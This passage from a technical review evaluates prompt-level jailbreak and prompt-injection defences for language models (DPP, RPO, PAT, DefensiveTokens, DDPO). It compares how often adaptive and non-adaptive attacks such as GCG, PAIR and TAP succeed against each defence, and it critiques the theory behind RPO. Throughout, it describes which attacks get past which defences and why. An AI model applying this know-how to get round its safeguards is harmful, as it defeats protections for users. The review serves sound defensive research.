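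| Model | Defence | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 62.7% | – | 81.4% |
| Llama-2 | Self-Reminder | 11.0% | 23.3% | 64.8% |
| Llama-2 | Goal Prioritization | 18.7% | 46.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2 | DPP | 4.7% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Mistral | None | 98.4% | – | 90.3% |
| Mistral | Self-Reminder | 46.8% | 81.0% | 88.8% |
| Mistral | System prompt | 48.4% | 96.6% | 85.0% |
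| Mistral | Goal Prioritization | 26.0% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
| Mistral | DPP | 2.4% | 50.7% | 75.1% |

DPP has the lowest average in every comparison, so the claim that it beats these rivals holds in the adaptive test. But every defence got worse, and on Mistral DPP's absolute increase of 48 points was as large as any other defence's. PAIR and TAP reached 100% against all three rivals on Mistral.

The averages also hide a change in ranking on Mistral. Non-adaptive GCG succeeded 2% of the time against DPP and 3% against Goal Prioritization, but adaptive GCG succeeded 39% and 11% of the time. On Llama-2, DPP held up better. Non-adaptive ICA succeeded 0% of the time against DPP and 2% against Goal Prioritization, but the rates rose to 16% and 66% once the invented examples included the patch. In both cases, the two defences were within two points of each other in the non-adaptive test but at least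 28 points apart when the attacker took them into account.

Some of DPP's lead may come from how the study set up the competing defences. Self-Reminder was designed to go on both sides of the query, but the version listed for this comparison is a single sentence. For Mistral, that sentence also addresses the model as ChatGPT. It's hard to say how much these choices affected the results.

Utility is harder to compare because the win rate depends on answer length. Xiong and colleagues found that letting unprotected Llama-2 write longer answers raised its win rate from 70.8% to 81.4%, so a patch that requests a thorough response could score higher just by making answers longer. On Llama-2, DPP slightly raised the win rate, while Goal Prioritization cut it by more than half. On Mistral, DPP lowered it by about 15 points. Xiong and colleagues' published abstract calls the effect on utility negligible,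 which is fair for the best Llama-2 patch but not for the Mistral one.

### Three starting sentences, and two positions

Xiong and colleagues repeated the search on Llama-2 from two more prototypes, in case the first patch had done well by luck. One resulting patch tells the model to examine "the past rules" and ignore any harmful instructions among them. The other reads, "Remember, you must stay alert, Llama-2, and avoid producing harmful or misleading content!"

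All three patches did well in the non-adaptive test, with attack success rates averaging between 2.5% and 4.3% over the six attacks. The "stay alert" patch had the lowest average in that test but the highest in the adaptive one, so a developer who chose a patch by its non-adaptive average would have picked the one that held up least well. The four adaptive attacks succeeded 23.9% of the time on average against "stay alert", compared with 15.9% against "thorough response" and 16.8% against "past rules". Much of that gap comes from Catastrophic, which succeeded 43.7% of the time against "stay alert".

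The "stay alert" patch also looks very much like a reworded Self-Reminder, and may have started as one. If so, comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the genetic search adds to a hand-written sentence. The average fell from 6.3% with Self-Reminder to 2.5% with the patch in the non-adaptive test, and from 24.1% to 23.9% in the adaptive test. Xiong and colleagues count the adaptive result as a win for DPP because all three of their patches beat every rival on average, but a 0.2-point difference is negligible. The patch did better than Self-Reminder against GCG and ICA, and worse against AutoDAN and Catastrophic.

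Small differences in these tables deserve little weight, because the preprint gives two non-adaptive GCG rates for what appears to be the same "stay alert" patch, 4% in one table and 8% in another.

The comparison of positions is much clearer. Xiong and colleagues trained three patches to go before the user's input and three to go after it, and attacked all six with GCG on Llama-2:

| Position | Starting prototype | Non-adaptive GCG | Adaptive GCG |
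|---|---|---|---|
| Before the input | 1 | 5% | 58% |
| Before the input | 2 | 17% | 54% |
| Before the input | 3 | 16% | 59% |
| After the input | 1 | 4% | 12% |
| After the input | 2 | 5% | 19% |
| After the input | 3 | 8% | 15% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 57% of the time against patches placed in front. GCG succeeded 55% of the time on this model without any patch, so these patches gave no protection against GCG once the attacker optimised against them. Patches placed at the end did reduce the success rate, to an average of 15%.

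In a non-adaptive test of the two patches from the first prototype, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the patch placed in front and 4% against the one placed at the end, a difference too small to justify preferring either. Under adaptive attack, the success rates were 58% and 12%.

The effect of position fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that GCG suffixes act largely through the formatting tokens just before the reply, because a patch at the end separates the suffix from those tokens. But Xiong and colleagues didn't examine the model's internals, and they compared the positions using one attack on one model. Putting the patch at the end is also not enough by itself, since the Mistral patch was there too and readable prompts from PAIR and TAP got past it most of the time.

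### Was the search strong enough?

An adaptive attack that does no better than a transferred one may only show that the search was weak. This is a concern on Llama-2, where adaptive AutoDAN did worse than the transferred version against RPO and barely better against Goal Prioritization (up from 52% to 53%) and DPP (up from 10% to 11%). On Mistral, the same method raised the success rate against DPP from 3% to 47%, so it can adapt to a patch in some settings. Most likely, AutoDAN's search made little headway against any of the defences on Llama-2. If so, its 11% against DPP is weak evidence that the patch is robust.

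*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for a very different defence, Progent, which controls an agent's tool calls from outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and a hand-written adaptive attack 2.6%. In the test based on the Slack messaging service, the rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2%. The paper cautions that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

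On Mistral, adaptive GCG succeeded only 11% of the time against Goal Prioritization, while PAIR and TAP succeeded every time. Anyone who had run only GCG would have wrongly concluded that Goal Prioritization was a strong defence for Mistral. The request lists did differ in length, and GCG can only append a short string, so the methods were not searching the same set of texts.

Xiong and colleagues did not run PAIR or TAP adaptively on Llama-2 because they judged both attacks already weak against it, and the baselines of 10% and 12% support that. Leaving them out was a sensible way to save computing time, but it means the adaptive evidence on Llama-2 comes from only two searches, one of which seems to have hardly worked, and two attacks that don't search for text. The 12% under adaptive GCG is the most informative figure, and it is a lower bound on what a better search would find.

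A hand-written attack in the same study, which told the model to disregard the patch, was weaker still. It worked for 1% of requests against DPP on Mistral and for none on Llama-2, whichever defence was in place. Xiong and colleagues take the Mistral result as further proof of robustness, but the attack was adaptive only in that its writer knew there was a patch, and TAP succeeded on 84% of requests against the same patched model. The Llama-2 result is even weaker evidence, as they partly recognise when they attribute it to the model's own refusal training.

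Defensive Prompt Patch also reports a test on ready-made jailbreaks from another public collection, JailbreakBench. DPP cut the ASR on Mistral from 41% to 1%, which the paper describes as generalising to unforeseen attacks. The prompts were new to the patch, but they had been prepared for a different model, Vicuna-13B, so both the defence and the attacks had to transfer.

### How far the claim of robustness holds

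Xiong and colleagues state in their abstract that DPP can "effectively thwart a wide range of standard and adaptive jailbreak techniques." The evidence on these two models supports this claim well for standard techniques, but whether it supports the claim for adaptive techniques depends on the model.

There is a reasonable case for the patch on Llama-2. It cut the success rates of all three shared attacks from 55% or more to 16% or less, without a measurable loss of utility, though it is unclear how hard the attackers tried. The claim that the patch thwarts the attack fails on Mistral, where it let through five in six requests after a modest number of ordinary queries, even if every rival patch let through all of them.

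The model mattered more than the patch. Unprotected Llama-2 complied with 10% of requests under PAIR and 12% under TAP, while Mistral with the patch complied with 84%. In 2024, a developer worried about these attacks would have gained far more protection by switching from Mistral to Llama-2 than by adding DPP to Mistral. The results also count against the hope that a good patch can make up for weak refusal training, which was part of the appeal of testing DPP on Mistral.

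Xiong and colleagues did publish the numbers that allow this criticism, at a time when many evaluations of defences had no adaptive test beyond a few hand-written prompts. But the favourable numbers are easier to find. The results tables on their project page contain only the non-adaptive rates, so a visitor sees an average attack success rate of 2.0% for Mistral and not the 46.9% under adaptive attack.

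Later researchers have also tested DPP on fixed inputs. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) added it to Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model that reads images as well as text, and tested it on prepared three-turn conversations. GPT-5-mini rated the safety of the replies from 1 to 5. DPP raised the mean rating from 2.42 to 3.74 when a harmful aim emerged gradually, and from 2.87 to 4.05 when the user revealed it at the start. Helpfulness in harmless conversations stayed about the same or improved slightly.

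These gains in safety, along with those of another prompt-based method, were the largest among the five defences they tested. But in conversations that opened with a harmful aim, the model's accuracy at picking out that aim from four options fell from 76% to 54%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the patch makes the model answer more cautiously, not that it helps the model recognise harmful intent. If so, an attacker could overcome the extra caution by making a request look harmless enough. Liu and colleagues did not test this, since they used the same conversations with and without the patch.

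The search method may explain much of this. It scores every candidate patch on a fixed set of harmful queries that don't change in response to the patch. A candidate can therefore reach the top of the pool by blocking those particular queries, even if similar ones would get past it.

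## Can a patch be trained in advance against an optimising attacker?

An obvious improvement on DPP's fixed set of harmful queries is to update the attacks as the patch changes. Two teams did this in 2024 by running an attack search while training the patch, so that new versions were trained against attacks on recent ones. In the better documented case, the finished patch still cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by about two-thirds. It isn't clear how much of that protection came from including the attack search in training.

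### Adversarial training with frozen weights

The idea comes from image classification, where changes that people can barely see may cause a program to misclassify a picture. In adversarial training, developers search for the most damaging small change to each training image and adjust the program's weights so that it classifies the altered image correctly. Then they search again, because the weights have changed. In symbols, they look for the weights w that minimise

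max over δ of loss(w, image + δ)

where δ is any change below a fixed size.

A developer who can't change a language model's weights can try to train a patch the same way. The patch d replaces w, and the attack text a replaces δ. This is harder because the developer has perhaps 20 tokens to adjust instead of billions of weights. The inner search is also much slower, because tokens can't shift slightly along a gradient as pixels can, so developers run a much reduced attack during training.

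### How RPO finds its suffix

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, turned this idea into RPO. The attacker minimises the same loss as before, the negative log-probability of a compliant phrase r. Call it L_attack(a, d) here, because the patch now changes too. The defender has a loss of its own, in which s is a refusal:

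L_refuse(a, d) = −log P(s | u ⊕ a ⊕ d)

RPO nests one inside the other. It looks for the d that minimises

L_refuse(a\*, d), where a\* is the a that minimises L_attack(a, d)

The worst attack text a\* depends on the patch d, so changing the patch can change the worst attack. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, though it isn't strictly one, because the two sides optimise different losses. The text that makes "Sure" most likely may not be the text that makes "I'm sorry" least likely.

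Solving the problem exactly would take a complete attack search for every candidate patch. RPO approximates it with a loop, which Zhou and colleagues ran on Llama-2-7B with 25 harmful requests and a 20-token suffix:

1. The program prepares three attacks on each request: a GCG string, a PAIR prompt and a role-play template from a public website. It generates the GCG and PAIR attacks with the current suffix in place, but never changes the template.
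2. For each request, it keeps the attack with the lowest L_attack.
3. Holding those attacks fixed, it uses gradients to shortlist replacements for the suffix's tokens, tries 64 swaps, and keeps the one with the lowest L_refuse summed over all the requests.
4. It repeats the third step, going back to the first every 50 steps, and stops after 500.

The defender therefore makes 500 moves and the attacker about ten. Between the attacker's moves, the program improves the suffix against fixed attack texts. DPP's search has the same weakness, but over a longer cycle. Zhou and colleagues also stop the inner attacker, GCG, once it breaks the current suffix or uses up its budget, so an attack that enters training may be only just strong enough to work.

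Choosing the worst of three attacks helps prevent the suffix from specialising in one of them. If the suffix stops GCG strings, PAIR prompts will have the lower attack loss at the next refresh and replace them. Zhou and colleagues report 0% attack success on Llama-2 even for GCG and PAIR attacks optimised against the finished suffix, though other evaluators have measured much higher rates for RPO.

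RPO's training objective contains no term for harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues found only small losses of utility. For example, Vicuna-13B's score on a ten-point conversation test fell from 6.57 to 5.96. Obidov, Yu and colleagues found much larger losses in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026). They asked Vicuna-13B harmless questions with alarming wording, such as a request for help from someone who had "bombed" a test. The model answered 91% of them without a patch and 12% with RPO. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%, fell from 55% to 26%, while Zhou and colleagues measured a fall of one point. The two teams may have trained different suffixes.

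### What the theory behind RPO establishes

Zhou and colleagues state that optimising their objective is guaranteed to improve robustness, even against unseen attacks. Their argument uses a reward between 0 and 1, with a high reward for an acceptable reply. An attacker tries to push the reward as low as possible. For a single request, four such minimum rewards matter:

| Attacks | Without the patch | With the patch |
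|---|---|---|
| Training attacks | B_T | D_T |
| New attacks | B_N | D_N |

According to Proposition 3.1, D_T − B_T, summed over the training requests, is at least zero under the training attacks. This is true of the best possible patch as long as the defender can choose to change nothing, but the bound would still hold if the patch brought no improvement. The formula also lets the defender choose a separate patch for each request, whereas RPO has to find one suffix for all of them, and its greedy search may miss the best one.

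For new attacks, a developer wants to know D_N − B_N, the amount by which the patch raises the reward when someone uses those attacks. Zhou and colleagues define the effectiveness of RPO against an "unknown adversary" differently, as

D_T − B_N

The definition compares the patched model under the training attacks with the unpatched model under the new ones. D_N does not appear in the definition, Proposition 3.3, Theorem 3.4 or the proofs in the appendix, so the theory never measures the patched model under a new attack.

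For example, suppose that B_T = 0.3 and B_N = 0.1 for one request, so the new attack is stronger. Suppose also that the patch raises the reward under the training attack to D_T = 0.9 but does nothing against the new attack, so D_N = 0.1. The true benefit against the new attack is zero, but Zhou and colleagues' quantity is 0.8, which is higher than the 0.6 that the patch gained against the training attack.

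Proposition 3.3 gives a lower bound for this quantity. The appendix splits it up as

D_T − B_N = (D_T − B_T) + (B_T − B_N)

Here D_T − B_T is the gain against the training attacks, and B_T − B_N compares the two attackers on the unpatched model. Zhou and colleagues then replace B_T − B_N, summed over the requests, with the share of requests on which the new attacks are stronger. The sum may be smaller than that share, although they claim it is at least as large. In the example the share is 1 and B_T − B_N is only 0.2, so the proposition would require 0.8 to be at least 1.6. If the new attacks are weaker than the training attacks, B_T − B_N is negative and the quantity falls below the training gain, which is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues conclude for that case.

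Theorem 3.4 extends the bound to requests outside the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives

average of (D_T − B_N) ≥ training gain − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) + np

where n is the number of training requests and p is the chance that the new attacks are stronger on a random request. Because of the plus sign before np, the guarantee gets better as the new attacker gets stronger. The accompanying text warns of the reverse, that RPO's effectiveness may degrade. The sign doesn't look like a misprint, because it follows from the definition: a stronger new attack lowers B_N, and subtracting a smaller number gives a larger result. Changing the plus to a minus would match the text but not the proof.

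The term is also too large, because the expected share of requests on which the new attacks are stronger is p, not np. With 25 requests and p = 0.5, the theorem adds 12.5 to a quantity that can't exceed 1.

The square-root term accounts for the small sample of training requests. With n = 25 and 95% confidence it is about 0.24, so this term alone allows the benefit to be 24 points smaller on new requests. The term is valid only if the defender chose the suffix without using those 25 requests, but RPO uses them to choose it. A standard correction for choosing among all 20-token suffixes raises the term above 2, which makes the bound useless.

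A much weaker guarantee does hold. If every new attack on a request already belongs to the set of training attacks, then D_N is at least as large as D_T, because the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower. This requires the defender to have found the worst attack in the training set, which has to include whatever a later attacker might try. RPO's loop selects about 250 attack texts and optimises the final suffix against only the last batch of 25. Any claim that RPO resists other attacks therefore has to rest on experiments.

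### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, built a similar loop with a more active attacker. Their patch, PAT, is a string of 15 tokens that goes before the user's input. The attacker has a string of its own after the request, and both sides update their strings in every round by GCG-style token swaps. The attacker chooses a to minimise

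−log P(r | d ⊕ u ⊕ a)

The defender then chooses d to minimise

α × [−log P(helpful answer | d ⊕ harmless question)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(s | d ⊕ u ⊕ a)]

The harmless questions come from real Bing searches, and α sets how much they count. Lowering α blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. At the value Mo and colleagues chose, Vicuna-7B's score on the conversation test rose slightly, from 6.55 to 6.68, and its accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

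The inner attacker in PAT never falls 50 steps behind the defence, as the one in RPO can. But it uses only one string at a time, which must work on all 25 harmful requests, and it never uses readable prompts. Mo and colleagues ran the loop for 100 rounds.

They tested the finished prefix in two ways. In the main test the attackers did not know about the defence. In a shorter test near the end of the paper, the attackers had both the model's weights and the defence, although Mo and colleagues regard robustness against such attackers as an ideal more than a practical goal. The two sets of results appear in separate tables, and putting them together gives the following success rates:

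| Model | Attack | No patch | PAT, non-adaptive | PAT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | AutoDAN | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| Llama-2-7B | TAP | 47% | 1% | 13% |

Every adaptive success rate is higher than the matching non-adaptive rate and lower than the rate without the patch. Averaged over the four attacks, the success rate on Vicuna is 74.5% without the patch, 2.3% in the non-adaptive test and 24.8% in the adaptive test. On Llama-2, the averages are 40.8%, 1.0% and 12.3%. The patch therefore prevents about 97% of the successes on both models in the non-adaptive test, and 67% to 70% in the adaptive test.

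Mo and colleagues compare the adaptive rates only with the baseline and conclude that PAT brings "reliable robustness". The drop from 92% to 23% is a real improvement, but an attacker using AutoDAN still succeeded on more than a third of requests on Vicuna, about half as often as without a patch. In their limitations section, they more cautiously say that the defence could weaken against attackers who know about it.

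GCG still succeeded 23% of the time on Vicuna, even though PAT had trained against it. The settings listed for the test attack match those of the inner attacker in string length, number of rounds and number of candidates per round. The test attack likely succeeded because the prefix had kept changing during training. Each version had to block only the current attack string, and the inner attacker then had one round to update the string. In the test, the attacker had 100 rounds against a fixed prefix.

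The study's exact figures for GCG and AutoDAN are uncertain because the judge searches for phrases associated with refusal, including "Hello" and "It seems", and so would count some harmful replies as refusals. Baselines also vary widely between papers. PAIR succeeded against unprotected Llama-2-7B 60% of the time in this study, 10% in Xiong and colleagues' and 4% in Zhou and colleagues'. The papers used different requests, attacking models and judges, so a rate of 15% under PAT can't be compared directly with a rate from another paper. Comparing the share of successful attacks that each defence removes is only a rough substitute.

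Obidov and colleagues also tested PAT and found much less protection than Mo and colleagues did, even without an adaptive attacker. Over nine types of attack, the average success rate on Vicuna-13B fell from 35% to 21%. On four other models it changed by less than three percentage points, and it rose on one of them. Obidov and colleagues were comparing PAT with their own defence, and a different training run may explain part of the gap. Still, the near-zero rates in Mo and colleagues' main test may depend on the models and attacks they chose.

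### Patches that nobody could type

The tokens in RPO and PAT come from the model's ordinary vocabulary. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead placed five new embeddings before the input and adjusted their values directly by gradient descent. In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, this gives the defender about 20,000 adjustable values. The search is easier than one over words, and it reaches inputs that no text can produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, the finished embeddings were more than a hundred times as large as those of ordinary tokens, measured by the sum of their absolute values. An attacker who can only write text cannot input embeddings of comparable size.

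DefensiveTokens are meant for prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues started from about 51,000 ordinary instructions, left half of them unchanged and planted one of two fixed kinds of injection in the others. If t stands for the five embeddings and x for an input, the loss is

−log P(y | t ⊕ x)

where y is the answer the unprotected model gave to the clean version of x. Training therefore pushes the model to answer as though the injection were absent. No attacker responds to the embeddings while they are changing, so DefensiveTokens offer a useful comparison with RPO and PAT.

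The evaluation used hand-written injections and then GCG. In both cases, the goal was to make the model print a single word. The GCG attacker knew the embeddings and computed gradients with them in place.

| Model | Hand-written, undefended | Hand-written, defended | GCG, undefended | GCG, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51.4% | 0.5% | 94.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 69.2% | 0.5% | 96.2% | 24.6% |
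| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% | 4.8% | 94.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% | 73.6% |
| Mean | 74.6% | 1.7% | 95.2% | 48.8% |

The embeddings reduced the number of successful hand-written injections by 98% and the number of successful adaptive GCG attacks by 49%. On a much larger set of fixed injections (31,000 cases), the mean success rate with the embeddings was 0.24%. Results varied more between models on a test with software tools, where the success rate fell from 33.0% to 0.6% on Llama3.1-8B but only from 23.5% to 15.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

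Some of the gap between 1.7% and 48.8% arises because GCG is a stronger attack even without adaptation. Chen and colleagues did not report results for GCG strings prepared without the embeddings, so the contribution of adaptation alone is unknown. The target output was also easy to elicit, because printing a harmless word does not conflict with a model's refusal training.

Patches written in words did much worse. A reminder to ignore instructions in the data and a sandwich defence gave no protection against GCG, which succeeded 98% of the time on average against the reminder and almost every time against the sandwich defence. A readable patch found by automated search lowered the success rate to 69%, but it made the models much less useful.

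Chen and colleagues also trained all of each model's weights on the same data with the same loss. GCG still succeeded 29% of the time on average, ranging from 3% on Llama3-8B to 49% on Falcon3-7B. Training five embeddings therefore achieved a good part of what full retraining did. The comparison also suggests that a patch's small size is only part of the problem, because the models remained vulnerable even after billions of weights were trained on two fixed kinds of injection.

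These embeddings work best at the start of the input, which is not the position Xiong and colleagues found best for DPP. When Chen and colleagues trained five embeddings to go at the end, no hand-written injection succeeded on Llama3.1-8B, but the model's win rate on ordinary questions fell from 29% to 5%. With the embeddings at the start, the win rate hardly changed. Chen and colleagues did not run GCG against the embeddings placed at the end.

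### Did later patches face an adaptive attack?

A method from December 2024 uses an attack loss without an attacker. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in LLMs through Defensive Suffix Generation*, optimised a suffix on very small models and then added it to larger ones. Their loss is

L_total = L_def − α log(L_adv)

where L_def is low when the model gives a safe reply and L_adv is low when it gives a harmful one. Minimising L_total makes safe replies more likely and harmful replies less likely, but the harmful requests themselves never change. For the test, Kim and colleagues put harmful questions to four models and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge the answers. They describe no attack optimised against the suffix, or any other jailbreak search.

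Even the baseline is uncertain because the two judges disagree. Without the suffix, GPT-3.5 rated 56% of Gemma-7B's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 rated 18% as harmful. The suffixes reduced the average of the two judges' rates on every model, by about 11 points overall. These results are for direct harmful questions, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

Obidov and colleagues introduced DDPO (Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization), which generates a different embedding for each input. The model processes the prompt up to a middle layer, where its internal states for harmful and harmless prompts differ most. A small network uses the state at that layer to produce one embedding, which joins the input to the next layer. DDPO doesn't change the language model's weights, but it is a borderline prompt-level defence because the embedding enters partway through the model.

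Obidov and colleagues trained the small network on 50 examples of GCG and hand-written jailbreaks, then tested it on 230 new prompts for each of nine attack types, seven of which it had not seen in training. The attacks' average success rates were between 0.4% and 1.4% on all five models, including Openchat, where attacks succeeded 71% of the time without a defence. With a fixed embedding trained on the same data and inserted at the same layer, Openchat's rate was 79%, so the network's ability to respond to each input evidently made a large difference.

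Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and can use both white-box and black-box methods, but they describe no attack that was optimised with DDPO running. Such an attack would be straightforward, since gradients pass through the small network as they do through the rest of the model. The attacker might look for a prompt whose internal state resembles that of a harmless question, so that the network produces the wrong embedding. The 1% rates therefore describe DDPO's performance only on new prompts from known attack methods.

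Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, tested a defence against attackers who revise their prompts. The defence keeps optimising its own prompt during an attack, so it trains against the real attacker instead of a simulated one. They report that it outperformed five other defences against five iterative attacks on three models. As one of these attacks progressed, the model's replies stayed closer to refusals than to harmful answers, while under a rival defence they drifted away from refusals. Because the defence might overfit to the narrow range of rewrites a single attacker tries, they damped the updates to limit this. The approach depends on seeing failed attempts, which an attacker with a private copy of the model need not reveal.

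### What the attacker in the loop contributes

The best way to measure the value of an inner attacker would be to train the same patch twice, once against frozen attacks and once against attacks updated as the patch changes, and then run the same adaptive attack on both. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Mo and colleagues report this experiment. The nearest comparison is between PAT and the DPP patches that Xiong and colleagues placed before the input, since both were tested on Llama-2-7B against adaptive GCG. The DPP patches gave no protection, while PAT cut the attack success rate from 36% to 12%. This is encouraging for in-loop training, but the two studies used different requests and GCG settings and allowed different kinds of text in the patch.

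If the inner attacker is weak, the defender's search can improve its score without making the model much safer. A patch scores well in training when the inner attacker does badly, either because few good attacks remain or because the search misses them. Suppose that against one patch, the inner search finds a text with a 5% chance of success, while the best text has a 60% chance. Against another, it finds a text with a 20% chance, while the best has a 25% chance. Training selects the first patch, although it is more vulnerable to an attacker who finds the best text.

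An inner attacker can also be strong but repetitive. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, where they used reinforcement learning to generate injections for training Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained the model's weights rather than a patch, but the same kind of loop generated the attacks. The attacking model received a reward whenever an injection worked, so once it found a successful wording, it produced more and more variations on it, and its attacks became concentrated on two templates.

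Training on these attacks had mixed results. The average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one family of attacks it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. On a set of only 40 cases, a genetic search succeeded 40% of the time after training, down from 57.5% before. He et al. then rewarded the attacker for using strategies it had not used before. During that run, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack against freshly trained defenders fell from 50% to 20%, while in a run without the extra reward it rose from 20% to 25%. These trends suggest that training on more varied attacks helps, although the final rates differ by only five percentage points.

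Training a patch against a strong attacker is hard because it takes so many queries. A full run of GCG takes a quarter of a million queries, so running it for each of RPO's 25 requests after each of its 500 updates would take about three billion, and would cover only one type of attack. A later attacker can use its whole budget against a single finished patch. The reinforcement learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues built ran many sessions against each defended system and learned from all of them, whereas the attacks in RPO's training loop were refreshed about ten times.

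## Why did one defence score 0% in one evaluation and over 90% in two others?

Three teams have run adaptive attacks on RPO, the suffix trained against a simulated attacker. Zhou and colleagues, who designed RPO, optimised GCG attacks with the suffix in place. None of 100 attacks succeeded on Llama-2, and one succeeded on Vicuna. Xiong and colleagues ran GCG against RPO on Llama-2 and reported a success rate of 92%. Nasr and colleagues reported 96% with GCG and 98% with reinforcement learning.

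The 0% is the easiest to explain, because GCG hardly worked on Llama-2 in that test even without the defensive suffix. The 1% on Vicuna and the 92% on Llama-2 are harder to explain.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Unnamed |
| Harmful requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | First 100 from AdvBench | HarmBench, number unstated |
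| Judge | Llama Guard, a classifier model | List of refusal phrases | Successes checked by hand |
| GCG search | About 256,000 candidates per request | About 256,000 candidates per request | GCG as first published, with about the same budget |

The three GCG searches had the same reported budget, so extra computing time can't explain the higher rates. The next table lists the main measured rates for RPO. "Transferred" covers both fixed attacks and attacks optimised on the unprotected model.

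| Model | Attack | Source | No patch | RPO, transferred | RPO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | GCG | Zhou and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | Zhou and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | GCG | Zhou and colleagues, HarmBench | 31.9% | 6.7% | not run |
| Llama-2 | GCG | Xiong and colleagues | 55% | 19% | 92% |
| Llama-2 | AutoDAN | Xiong and colleagues | 64% | 28% | 17% |
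| Llama-2 | ICA | Xiong and colleagues | 69% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | Xiong and colleagues | 10% | 6% | not run |
| Llama-2 | TAP | Xiong and colleagues | 12% | 6% | not run |
| Llama-2 | Base64 | Xiong and colleagues | 99% | 0% | not run |
| Llama-2 | Catastrophic | Xiong and colleagues | no figure | not run | 65.3% |
| Vicuna | GCG | Zhou and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 58% | 0% | 1% |
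| Vicuna | PAIR | Zhou and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 82% | 16% | 20% |
| Vicuna | Role-play template | Zhou and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 79% | 70% | not run |
| Vicuna | AutoDAN | Zhou and colleagues, HarmBench | 65.9% | 59.5% | not run |
| Unnamed | GCG | Nasr and colleagues | no figure | no figure | 96% |
| Unnamed | Reinforcement learning | Nasr and colleagues | no figure | no figure | 98% |

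### What chance can explain

A success rate measured on 100 requests is an estimate of the rate on all requests of that kind. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The exact interval is 1.1% to 9.9% for 4 successes in 100, and 6.4% to 20.0% for 12 in 100.

Those two counts are the transferred and adaptive GCG results for DPP on Llama-2. The rise is probably real, but the intervals overlap, so 100 requests aren't enough to be confident.

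For 0 successes in 100, the upper limit comes from asking how high the true rate p could be before a clean sheet became a one-in-20 event:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

A result of 0% means the true rate is probably below 3% for that attack, that judge and that kind of request. With 1,000 requests, this upper limit would fall to about 0.3%.

Some of the differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Adaptive PAIR's rise from 16% to 20% on Vicuna is well within sampling error, as are adaptive ICA's fall from 42% to 36% on Llama-2 and the gap between Xiong and colleagues' 92% and Nasr and colleagues' 96%. That gap is within sampling error whether Nasr and colleagues used 100 requests or all 400 in HarmBench.

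But chance can't explain the main disagreement. The interval for 92 successes in 100 runs is 85% to 96%, far above the 3% upper limit for Zhou and colleagues' result. Chance also can't explain the rise from 19% to 92% when GCG adapts to RPO, or the fall from 58% to 1% on Vicuna. Even without any defence, two teams that ran GCG on Llama-2 with the same nominal budget got 2% and 55%, a gap that chance can't explain either.

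These intervals assume that the requests are independent, but the full AdvBench list contains duplicates and near-duplicates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a reduced set of 50 AdvBench requests for this reason. A hundred requests with repeats provide less information than a hundred different ones, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than these intervals indicate.

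### An attack that fails without the patch

GCG succeeded on 2 of 100 requests against Llama-2 without RPO, so the attack success rate with a blank suffix would have been about 2%. If the true rate were 2%, a test on 100 requests would show no successes 13% of the time. The 0% result therefore barely distinguishes a perfect defence from one that does nothing.

Dividing the defended rate by the baseline doesn't help, because RPO's 100% reduction is a reduction from only two successes. The confidence interval for the baseline runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so the data would even fit a suffix that made the attack slightly more effective. PAIR has the same problem on this model, since its baseline was 4%. Zhou and colleagues describe Llama-2 with RPO as fully robust on JailbreakBench, but most of that robustness comes from the model rather than from RPO.

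Zhou and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on JailbreakBench, although HarmBench would have been a better test. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded 31.9% of the time on unprotected Llama-2, and RPO cut the rate for transferred attacks to 6.7%. This is good evidence that RPO protects against old attacks, but an adaptive test on the same requests could have revealed a failure.

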